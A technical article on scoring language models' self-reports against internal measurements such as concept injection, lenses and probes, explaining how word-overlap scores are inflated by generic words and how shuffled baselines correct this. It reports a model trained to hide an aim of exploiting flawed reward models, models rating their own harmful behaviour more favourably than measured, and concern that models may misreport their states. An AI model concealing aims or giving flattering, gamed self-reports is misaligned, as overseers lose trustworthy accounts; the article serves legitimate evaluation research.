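# Scoring language models' self-reports against measured internal states: how scores are inflated and how to prevent it

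## How a model's report is compared with its measured internal state

Self-report scoring means checking what a language model says about its own workings against a separate measurement of those workings. A language model is a program that continues text, and to do so it computes many intermediate numbers that never appear in its answers. When a user asks what is going on inside it, it usually gives a fluent answer, but the fluency is weak evidence that the answer is accurate. Models learn from text in which people often describe their own minds, so they can produce a convincing description that does not depend on their internal numbers at all. Mostly since 2025, researchers have measured these numbers separately and checked whether the description fits them, though deciding what counts as a fit is much of the difficulty.

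Here, a model's "internal state" means its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, at one layer and token position. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than a hundred thousand entries. The model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B). For each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. At the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, it holds what the model needs to predict the next token, and a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, converts it into one score for every vocabulary entry.

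### The scoring procedure

To score a model's self-report, researchers need a reference, which is a separate measurement or manipulation of the internal state. Many papers call this the ground truth, although it is often an estimate. The researchers then ask the model an open question ("What's going on in your mind right now?") or one that calls for a yes or no, or a number. For example, in *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy they were from 0 to 9. The model's answer is the self-report, which the researchers convert into something a computer can compare, such as a digit, a named concept or a set of words. They match it against the reference using a rule they have chosen, then average the scores over many trials. Ideally, they also compare this average with the one that a model with no access to its own state would get.

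*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) defines the comparison as a measurement with five parts, (p, o, a, q, s): an ordinary benchmark prompt p, an internal object o such as the residual stream at one layer, an operation a that alters the object, a question q for the model, and a function s that scores the answer. Each item runs twice, with and without the alteration. The notation is useful partly because it shows that the scoring function is a choice, like the other parts. The questions cover whether anything changed, how sure the model is, where the change was, what kind of change it was, and what it removed. Each question has its own scoring rule because a single score cannot represent all five answers.

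Turning words into scorable units requires many small decisions about what counts as a match. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that give in to a majority still carry their original premise internally, looks for named entities in a ranked list of tokens. The method keeps only the first token of each word in a name, ignores very short words and words like "University", drops any token that two rival names share, and takes the best rank among those left. A name counts as a hit if that rank is in the top 100, and the final score is the hit rate minus that of a control name. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) instead counts how many of the top 100 tokens match a curated word list. In a setting about German cities, this gave 12 hits, including "Germany", "Deutschland" and "GmbH" (the abbreviation for a German limited company), though whether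 "GmbH" should count is a judgement call.

In both cases, the researchers supplied the words to look for. When the words come from the model's own report, the simplest rule is an overlap score, which counts the words that the report and the reference share. The model's output then determines one of the two sets of words being compared.

### Where the reference comes from

The most direct reference for checking a model's report is an internal state that researchers put there themselves. In concept injection, they take a vector v that represents a known concept, such as bread, and add it to the residual stream while the model is running. The state h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The researchers then know what they added, though perhaps not everything it represents in the model.

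A lens leaves the model alone and turns an internal state into a ranked list of vocabulary words. The words at the top of the list are the readout. The simplest version, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at some intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix to it as though the remaining layers did not exist. This works reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones, since the layers in between change how the vector represents things. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, adds a correction:

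lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the formula, h is the residual-stream vector at the layer of interest, and J is a matrix that maps h to the form it would have, on average, at the last layer. The function norm rescales the result as the model does before its final step. W_U then gives every vocabulary entry a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, without changing their order. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the formula is the logit lens.

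To compute J, the researchers calculate how a small change to the state at one position would change the final-layer state at that position and every later one. For a single prompt, this gives a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer. The averaging is meant to keep what a state generally disposes the model to say and remove effects specific to one context.

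In one demonstration, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about an old painting, and "orange" was the top lens word across a range of layers. In another, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the readout showed "Soccer", and when the researchers swapped the Soccer component of the state for a Rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". So a readout can pick up part of the state that affects the report. An outside review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, replicated the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. But the words in a readout can depend on the language of the text used to fit the lens. For the same Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) obtained "London" with a J-lens fitted on English text and 伦敦, the Chinese name, with one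 fitted on Chinese text.

A probe is narrower than a lens because the researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a direction in the space of activations that represents one property, and the measurement is how far the model's state lies along it. For wellbeing, Martorell and Bianchi had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and took the difference, scaled by how much each coordinate varies. To check the probes without using any ratings, they pushed a model along a probe direction and tested whether an outside judge model could tell which reply was happier. The judge's median accuracy was 82% across all models and concepts. Because a probe gives a number, it can easily be compared with a 0-to-9 rating without matching words.

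The remaining kind of reference is a second model that describes activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training on about a million examples. Natural language autoencoders, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), also produce prose but learn without labelled answers. Prose is convenient to compare with a self-report, but a language model also wrote the reference, so the reference may be made up too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

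### Lindsey's concept-injection experiment

Much of this work builds on one experiment. Lindsey (2026) injected known concepts into Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first put online by Anthropic in 2025).

The vectors came from 50 randomly chosen words, such as dust, trumpets, origami and bread. For each word, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded the activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued through the answer. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model,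 layer and strength.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, affirm that there was an injected thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The affirmation also had to come before the concept word or along with it. This order matters because injection pushes a model towards talking about the concept whether or not it has detected anything, and the model can then infer from an out-of-place word in its own answer that something is odd. One answer denied any injected thought, produced the unrelated word "amphitheaters", and then reversed itself. Another, given after an injection of the ocean vector, was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Both fail under these criteria, though a score that only looked for the concept word would have passed them.

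Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, or about ten in a cell of 50, at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the model. This was the peak across the settings tested, not a typical rate. Without an injection, the production models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials, which is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%. This control matters because a model that answered yes a fifth of the time regardless of injection could achieve part of the 20% success rate. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, generally had high false-positive rates, as did some variants whose training discouraged refusals. After Lindsey subtracted false positives, no base model scored above zero.

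Lindsey checked whether the injection makes a model more inclined to say yes in general by using the same vectors on unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Affirmative answers did not increase. Lindsey also checked whether the model claimed a detection because that was the easiest way to talk about the concept. When the prompt allowed it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was 18%, about the same as before.

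Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the state as a state and base its report on that representation, instead of translating an impulse directly into words. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for this fourth condition. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) applies the same conditions to a task where the visible text stays fixed while the position of the injection varies, so a correct report of the position cannot come from the text.

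Other groups have since found the effect in open models, and their results show why it helps to score detection of an injection separately from naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection on up to 53.9% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple".

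*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports four rates: how often a model claims a detection when a concept has been injected, how often it does so when none has, how often it both detects and names the concept, and how often it names the concept after researchers have written the opening of its answer to claim a detection. The detection rate also depends on the model's willingness to answer. Removing the direction that drives refusals in Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found that signs of detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model are strong in the middle layers but fade before the model answers, so the rate in sampled answers may understate how often the model detects an injection internally.

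### Gamed scores and invalid scores

A score is gamed when it rises without the reports getting better, whether or not anyone intends it. Ferrara gives the clearest example, a model that answers "something changed" on every run. Its raw detection rate is perfect, but it performs exactly at chance when those runs are compared with sham runs, in which nothing was altered.

Word matching leaves more room for inflated scores. In the citrus example above, the top lens words at some intermediate layers were "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". A report such as "My thinking was focused and my thoughts were clear" would share three of those six words without mentioning fruit. "I had an orange in mind" would be correct but share none. If researchers picked prompts by this score, or trained on it, they would get more empty reports like the first.

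A score is invalid when it measures something other than the model's knowledge of its state, even though the score may be stable and the model may be doing nothing suspicious. Martorell and Bianchi took probe readings over the model's reply before the rating question and again at the start of its answer to that question. Among the pairs of model and concept with a clear positive association, the earlier reading explained on average 2.0% of the variation in the ratings and the later one 13.6%. The rating question had moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. A study that took only the later reading would have found the stronger association, but it would have scored the ratings against a state that the question had changed. A rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own concept in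 only 9 of 32 cases, so the ratings were not specific either.

A reader can accept every number in a detection experiment and still dispute the experiment's validity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections accurately, but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it.

Subtracting the score a stock answer would get corrects for a model that always says yes, but not for a probe reading taken at the wrong moment. I don't expect one fix to correct both faults, and nothing in the evidence suggests that one would.

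### What depends on the scores

Self-reports are of practical interest mainly for oversight, because it would be very useful to ask an AI system what it did and why and get a reliable answer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a separate "observer" role to the model Qwen3.6-27B and trains it to answer questions about the assistant, rewarding answers that agree with the assistant's actual behaviour. The observer is scored by AUROC, the probability that a random case of misbehaviour gets a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across tests for misbehaviour such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the transcripts, 0.796 for activation oracles and 0.776 for simply asking the assistant. Two larger models that learned from the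 same data but did not share the assistant's weights reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer uses information that isn't in the transcript. Because the observer's answers were checked against behaviour, the result doesn't show how well an observer would describe an internal state that never shows in what the assistant does.

Models can score much worse when their reports are compared with an internal reference. Ferrara asked eight open-weight models whether their own computation had changed, and over 11,216 paired trials their answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, no better than guessing. A simple probe on the same activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the activations contained information that the models' reports left out. Ferrara concludes that oversight methods that rely on a model's own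 account need to be validated against an internal reference. A model fine-tuned for this kind of report scored almost perfectly, so training can teach the ability, at least for one narrow task. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Li would like such training to become a standard part of model development. Any score used as a training target would then need to be hard to game.

The scores also affect how seriously to take what models say about themselves. In welfare assessments, which consider whether a model might have interests that matter morally, developers already ask models to rate their own sentiment. An inflated score would make those ratings seem more credible than they are, whether the model reports contentment or distress. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from the injection results, but is also concerned that models that can read their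 own states might learn to misreport them. The most important job of interpretability research could then be building lie detectors for self-reports.

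## Why word overlap rewards filler and generic words

An overlap score treats the model's report as a set of different words, R, and the readout as another set, M, of k words. Let h be the number of words that appear in both sets. The usual measures divide h by different totals:

- Recall is h / k, the share of the readout that the report mentions.
- Precision is h / |R|, where |R| is the number of words in the report. It is the share of the report that appears in the readout.
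- Jaccard similarity is h / (|R| + k − h), the share of all the different words in the two sets that they have in common.

These measures depend only on how many words match and how long the two lists are, not on which words match. If a model is holding lemons in mind and both "lemon" and "thinking" appear in its report and in the readout, each adds one to h, although "thinking" would have matched on most other trials too. A generic word is one that, like "thinking", appears in the readouts of most states. Filler is text in a report that makes no claim about the particular state but may still produce matches.

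### What a constant report can score

A constant report is the same list of words whatever the internal state. It contains no information about the state, so a sound score should give it no credit. Under recall, its expected score is easy to work out. Let f(w) be the frequency of word w, meaning the fraction of all readouts that contain it. On any one trial, a word in the constant report C adds 1/k to recall if the readout contains it and nothing if it doesn't. Over many trials it therefore adds f(w)/k on average, and the whole report gets the sum:

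expected recall of C = (1/k) × Σ f(w), summed over the words w in C

The formula holds even when some words tend to occur together, because averages add whether or not the words are independent. So the best constant report of a given length lists the most frequent words. Anyone who had looked through a few dozen readouts could write a good one without access to the state on the trial being scored.

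Suppose there are 100 internal states, each with a readout of ten words. "Thinking", "answer" and "question" are in every readout. The other seven words in each readout appear in no other readout. A constant report gives "thinking", "answer", "question" and "sentence" for every state, and always matches three words, since "sentence" is in none of the readouts. An informed report contains only two words, both unique to the state's readout. The table gives the scores for these two reports and a few others.

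| Report | Words | Matches | Recall | Precision | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinking", "answer", "question", "sentence" | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |
| Two correct specific words | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| "thinking" alone | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Two correct specific words, "thinking", "answer", "question" | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two correct specific words and eight wrong ones | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
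| All 703 words found in any readout | 703 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Either word of the informed report would be enough to identify the right state among the 100, while the constant report doesn't narrow the choice at all. Recall and Jaccard similarity still score the constant report higher. An informed report would need four correct specific words to beat it on recall.

Precision correctly ranks the informed report above the constant one here, but only because the constant report includes "sentence". Without that word, its precision would also be 1.00. A constant report's expected precision is the average frequency of its words, so using only the most frequent word maximizes it, and "thinking" alone does as well as two correct specific words. Combining precision and recall doesn't help either. The usual combination is their harmonic mean, F1, which equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the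 Jaccard similarity. F1 therefore ranks any two reports in the same order as Jaccard, which gives the constant report 0.43 and the informed one 0.33.

Filler also raises an informed model's score. Adding the three generic words to the informed report increases its recall from 0.20 to 0.50, so most of its score comes from words that would have matched on any trial. A researcher who saw only the 0.50 could not tell how much of it came from the two specific words. A shuffled baseline, which scores reports against the readouts of other trials, would show this.

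### What longer reports do to each measure

Adding words to a report can never lower its recall, because a right word raises it by 1/k and a wrong one leaves it unchanged, as in the row with eight wrong words. This matters because models usually answer in paragraphs. A report of 150 different words, each with only a 2% chance of being in a ten-word readout, would on average match three of them and score 0.30, the same as the constant report, without using any very common word. Recall also limits how high a short report can score, since n words can match at most n of the k. A model that correctly answered only "orange" could not score above 0.10.

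With precision, adding a word raises the expected score only if the word's chance of being in the readout is higher than the report's current precision. The informed report has a precision of 1.00, so adding any word that isn't certain to be in the readout lowers its expected score. Precision therefore favours very short reports. A report with five correct words and one wrong one scores 0.83, less than the single word "thinking" scores in the example.

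Jaccard similarity also penalises wrong words, but less heavily. If the two sets contain U different words in total and share h of them, adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is above h / (U + h + 1). For the informed report, which has two correct words, this threshold is 2/13, or about 15%. The model could therefore raise its expected score by adding any word that appears in more than about 15% of readouts, even with no reason to think the word applies.

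Fixing the length of reports removes the incentive to pad them. If all reports have the same number of words, and all readouts do too, every measure ranks reports by h alone. Three matching generic words would still score the same as three correct specific ones, but stop lists and frequency weights deal with that problem.

Increasing the readout length k can also raise precision but never lower it, because the report stays the same while the readout gains words to match. *Silent Dissent* and *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* both used the top 100 tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates that around 25 J-lens directions are active above chance at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That count isn't calculated the same way as the ranked list, but it suggests that the lower-ranked tokens in a top-100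 list may have little to do with the state.

### Why readouts contain the same words

Real readouts are less uniform than those in the example above, where the same three words appeared every time, but they also repeat words, especially when the model is told to introspect. In one demonstration, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model counted to five. Until the last few layers, "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" were near the top of the J-lens readout, along with "halfway" and "done", which tracked the progress of the count. A report about an AI having thoughts and consciousness would match several of these words, though not "halfway", the one specific to this state. The same report would probably match several words on any other task that came with an instruction to introspect.

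In the citrus example, the list contains "orange" but also "thoughts", "thinking", "imagine" and "imagery", which all express the idea that the model is holding something in mind. An overlap score can count that one idea four times, but "orange" only once. The Anthropic researchers note that breaking a state down into a small set of J-lens directions usually gives a less redundant list than taking the top k words.

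*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives frequencies that can be used in the formula for a constant report. While Claude models narrated their stream of consciousness, the researchers counted how often each word appeared in the top ten at each token position and layer in a band of middle layers. "Thinking" appeared in 58% of these readouts, "thoughts" in 23%, "feeling" in 17% and "conscious" in 7%. A constant report of those four words would have an expected recall of (0.58 + 0.23 + 0.17 + 0.07) / 10, or about 0.105. That is slightly more than the 0.1 a model would get for correctly naming one specific word. The best four-word constant report might score higher, because the researchers picked words that had become more common than on ordinary prompts, and other words may have been more common overall.

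Generic words also appear in readouts when the prompt doesn't ask about introspection. The same researchers studied a model that others had trained to please flawed reward models (the systems that score answers during training) and to hide this aim. They took readouts at the start of its replies to neutral questions, requests that touched on one of the flaws, and questions about the model itself. In the examples they show, words like "ai", "chat", "assistant", "bot" and "prompt" dominated for all three kinds of prompt. "Reward" and "bias" also appeared, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. If the trained model had reported "I am an AI assistant answering a prompt in a chat", it would have matched several words in the readout but missed "reward" and "bias", the two that hinted at its hidden aim.

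A generic word such as "thinking" can be a true report, since a model told to introspect may well represent the idea of thinking. When the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from part of the middle layers, the models wrote about themselves in a more detached and mechanical way, which suggests that what those directions represent affects what the models write. But "thinking" is true of most of the states in such an experiment, so it does little to distinguish them. If only half the prompts involved introspection, the word would at least help to tell the two halves apart.

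Some generic words may come from the lens itself. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the J-lens will produce many false positives. It also suggests why English words might outrank their equivalents in other languages. If common tokens have larger vectors, their scores vary more, so they will tend to appear more often among the highest scores.

*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2, a model from 2019. It checked how highly each lens ranked the token GPT-2 gave the highest probability of coming next. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the matrix J made it better than the logit lens at seven of them. But its top words were now commas, spaces and other filler, and only nine different tokens ever came first across 60 prompts. The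 measure had rewarded a readout that barely depended on the prompt. The author also found that a fixed offset, which GPT-2 adds to each token's score whatever the context, had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. This was a small test on very small models, the improvement came from a deliberately altered lens, and many newer models have no such offset. It is still a good reason to read the top words before trusting a score based on them.

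The way the J-lens works produces some overlap between its readout and a model's report, because the lens picks up what the model is disposed to say. Asking a model about its inner life makes it more likely to say "thinking", so the word can appear in both.

### Stock self-descriptions

Reports also become generic for reasons unrelated to how they are scored. The largest test of this, Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), examined whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour are about the model that gives them. It used nine behavioural evaluations, covering areas such as flattery, lying under pressure and tool misuse, and twelve model entries from six labs. Six entries were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning.

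Each evaluation measures how often a model shows some behaviour in each of many conditions. In the flattery test, for example, a condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions. A correlation (r) of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

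When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of +0.04 with what they did. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.16. When the models saw the exact test items, the correlations rose to +0.24 for predictions about themselves and +0.28 for predictions about AI agents in general, a difference well within the margin of error. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at +0.35. Models' answers correlated with their own behaviour at +0.27 and with other models' behaviour at +0.25, a difference of only 0.02.

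Similarity between models does not fully explain these low numbers. The researchers estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to one model ranges from about 4%, on a test of which exam subjects are hard, to about 97%, on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. On the policy tests, then, there was plenty for a model to know about itself, and there is a little evidence that models know some of it. After allowing for what other models' behaviour already predicted, the researchers still found a correlation of +0.12 between answers based on the exact items and the model's own behaviour, although they point out that this could come from reading the items well.

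The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering. For behaviours that are harmful at high rates, models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the items. Blandfort and Pawar think models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies.

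Their scoring method avoids one of the faults of word overlap, because a constant prediction scores zero. But answers about AI agents in general still scored +0.28. Those answers vary with the situation, as a sensible outsider's would, so a method that gives constant reports no credit can still reward reports that would fit any model in the same situation. The researchers could see this only because they had asked the generic version of the question.

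Blandfort and Pawar studied predictions of behaviour, and a model that is bad at those could still be able to report a current internal state. Dadfar's *When Models Examine Themselves* (February 2026) gives more direct evidence about vocabulary. Dadfar asked Claude, ChatGPT and Grok models to make 1,000 numbered observations of their own processing in a single answer, inventing words for what they found, and to finish with one word. Over 145 runs, "shimmer", "pulse", "resonance", "loop" and "fold" came up in all three model families. Dadfar argues, unconvincingly, that these words can't simply come from training text, since different training sets should lead to different words. The companies' training sets very likely share a great deal of public text, including a lot of writing about minds and machines.

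The prompt also had a large effect on the words. With a neutral prompt, all 34 final words were about experience, such as "WONDERING" and "PRESENCE". When the prompt said that the model was just processing and had no inner life, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, often "PROCESS". The internal states may have changed too, but if an overlap score gave credit for words like these, much of the credit could come from the prompt's wording.

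### Word counts and the "loop" result

Dadfar also claims that some of this vocabulary does track the model's internal state. This claim is based on word counts rather than overlap with a readout, so it is vulnerable to the same problem with length.

Dadfar ran the 1,000-observation task 50 times on the open model Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the activations at an early layer for every token. For each run, Dadfar counted words in the "loop" family (loop, recursive, circular, iteration and cyclical) and calculated the autocorrelation of the activations, which here means how well the size of the activation vector at one token predicts its size at the next. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002). Dadfar interprets this to mean that the model generates text about loops when its processing is repetitive.

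The counts are raw totals per run, and runs of this task can range from about 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. A longer run contains more of almost every word. If autocorrelation also rises with length, word counts and autocorrelation will be correlated even if the model's choice of words has nothing to do with its state. When two quantities are related only through a third, their correlation is the product of their correlations with it. If word counts and autocorrelation each had a correlation of 0.66 with length, that would produce the whole 0.44.

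Dadfar argues that length is not a confound because it is "downstream of the introspective process". In this view, a model that examines itself more deeply writes more and uses more introspective words. If that were true, adjusting for length would wrongly remove part of a real effect. But the argument assumes that longer answers come from deeper self-examination, which is close to what Dadfar is trying to show. A run can also be long because the model gets stuck repeating itself. In another experiment in the same study, Dadfar left out nine such runs because "the looping itself inflates the count". Repetition might well raise autocorrelation too.

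The claim is about which words the model chooses, so the natural test is the number of "loop" words per thousand words, even if deeper introspection did produce longer answers. Dadfar does measure introspective vocabulary per thousand characters elsewhere in the study.

The study has two controls meant to answer this objection. One tests ten control words, including "the", "and", "system" and "pull", against five measurements of the activations. Of the 50 correlations, 16 were significant, when chance would give two or three. Most of these involved spectral power, a measure of slow oscillations that grows with the length of the text, and "the" reached 0.65 on it. For autocorrelation, the highest control word was "pull", at 0.40, and the rest were below 0.32. Dadfar counts this in favour of "loop", since no control word reached 0.44. However, with 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval around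 0.44 goes from about 0.18 to 0.64, which is too wide to distinguish 0.44 from 0.40. "Pull" also did almost as well as "loop" even though it doesn't describe loops. It is the prompt's name for each numbered observation, so its count probably depends largely on how many observations the model wrote.

The other control tests for the same correlation in text that isn't about the model. Dadfar had Llama write 25 descriptive pieces on subjects such as roller coasters, knitting and motorway interchanges. These contained about nine times as many "loop" words per run as the self-examinations (39 compared with 4.4), but the correlation between loop words and autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the link is specific to self-examination, and that length can't explain it because the descriptive pieces were longer.

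This control is weak. With 25 texts, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was at least 0.53, which is higher than the effect it was supposed to rule out. The observed correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.44. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives p ≈ 0.10, so the data don't clearly show that "loop" behaves differently in the two settings. The descriptive pieces were longer on average, but this matters little because length can create a correlation only if it varies from one text to another. If all 25 essays were long and similar in length, length would produce no correlation.

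Dadfar adjusted directly for length when testing the word "surge", whose link with the peak size of the activations also appeared in descriptive text. The correlation hardly changed (0.60 before and 0.58 after). Dadfar reports no such adjustment for "loop", though one was possible.

Some results from a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, hold up better. Words in the "mirror" family correlated with spectral power at 0.62. When Dadfar divided the power by the number of tokens, the correlation was still 0.60, while the correlation for every control word fell below 0.13. If length explained the result, "the" should also have kept a sizeable correlation. The same step eliminated another apparent finding, a correlation between "resonance" and a different band of spectral power, which fell from 0.45 to −0.04. In descriptive text the correlation for "mirror" was −0.09, and the difference from 0.62 is too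 large to attribute to chance. The results don't explain why talk of mirrors should go with slow oscillations in the activations, and Dadfar did not test whether changing the oscillations would change the words.

Dadfar suggests a better test for future work, checking whether autocorrelation within a single run is higher in the passages where the model talks about loops. Total run length could not explain a difference between passages, because it would be the same for all of them.

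## Correcting for lucky and stock answers

If a model gives the same report for every state, that report will, on average, fit its own state no better than it fits any other. Researchers can therefore detect stock answers by checking whether each report fits its own state better than it fits the others, without having to decide which words are generic.

### Matched and mismatched pairs

The shuffled baseline makes this check with whatever score the researchers already use. Let s(i, j) be the score of the report from trial i against the readout from trial j:

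- The matched score is the average of s(i, i), which pairs each report with its own readout.
- The mismatched score is the average of s(i, j) over all pairs in which i and j differ.
- The corrected score is the matched score minus the mismatched score.

If the report never changes, s(i, j) depends only on the readout. Each readout then has the same weight in both averages, so the averages are equal and the corrected score is zero. This is true of recall, precision, Jaccard similarity and any other measure that compares one report with one readout.

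In the example with 100 states and ten-word readouts, the constant report's recall falls from 0.30 to 0. The informed report's recall stays at 0.20 because its two specific words appear in no other readout.

Researchers can also test whether a report identifies the state it describes. They compare the report with N candidate readouts, only one of which belongs to it, and choose the best fit, breaking ties at random. If a model always gives the same report, they choose correctly 1/N of the time on average. The table applies both corrections to the example.

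| Report | Matched recall | Mismatched recall | Corrected score | Right state picked from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "thinking", "answer", "question", "sentence" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1% |
| Two correct specific words | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| Two correct specific words, "thinking", "answer", "question" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 100% |
| All 703 words found in any readout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1% |
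| All the specific words of 50 states, including the right one | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2% |

The 350-word report in the last row only halves the number of possible states, but it has the highest corrected score because recall doesn't penalize wrong words, and subtracting a baseline doesn't change that. Picking the state from a list of candidates ranks this report correctly, at 2%, but with this method one correct specific word scores as well as seven. Adding candidates, or choosing ones that resemble the right state, makes the test harder.

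Whether filler changes the corrected score depends on the measure. Recall adds up word by word, so the three generic words raise the matched and mismatched scores equally and leave the corrected score unchanged. With Jaccard similarity, the same words raise the informed report's corrected score from 0.20 to 0.25. With precision, they lower it from 1.00 to 0.40. Under all three measures, the shuffled baseline removes all credit for a constant report.

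For recall, each word's contribution to the corrected score is proportional to the covariance between its presence in the report and its presence in the readout. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, this covariance is the phi correlation. A word raises the score only if the model uses it more often when it is in the readout than when it isn't.

A corrected score can still be above zero by luck. Researchers can estimate how large a score chance alone could produce by shuffling the pairs many times and looking at the spread of results. Ferrara did something similar for probes, not reports, by retraining each probe 200 times on shuffled labels. With 48 test items, about one shuffle in twenty gave an accuracy at least 12.5 percentage points above chance. Both probes trained on the real labels were at least 25 points above chance. Ferrara had originally planned to compare the largest shuffled result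 with a fixed threshold, but that result tends to grow as shuffles are added, so the test gets harder to pass as the estimate of chance improves.

### When wrong guesses are common words

Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with 821 injected concepts shows why a score for naming concepts needs correcting for lucky and stock answers. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B both detected injections more often than they named the concept. Llama's detection rate peaked at 31.7% and its naming rate at 12.9%. These rates cover only coherent answers. Qwen's best naming rate came from injecting at layer 70, which made many more of its answers incoherent, so that rate describes a selected set of trials.

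"Apple" dominated Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. "Dog" accounted for 6.0% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 5.0% of Llama's. Word frequency alone can't explain this, since "apple" makes up only 0.003% of the words in a large collection of film and television subtitles. Qwen may treat "apple" as a more typical word. It gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word", but 2.4% when asked to "Pick a random word". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Llama's were also more common words.

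These habits had little effect on the naming score in this experiment, because neither "apple" nor "dog" is on the list of 821 concepts. They could matter more in a small test that used everyday nouns. Suppose there were ten such nouns, including "apple", and the model guessed "apple" every time. It would score 100% on the apple trials, and a researcher looking at each concept separately might conclude that the model was especially good at recognising that one. Subtracting the rate at which it says "apple" on the other trials, which is also 100%, reduces the apple score to zero. The model's overall score would be 10%, the same as chance, if each noun came up equally often, and higher if "apple" came up more often than the others.

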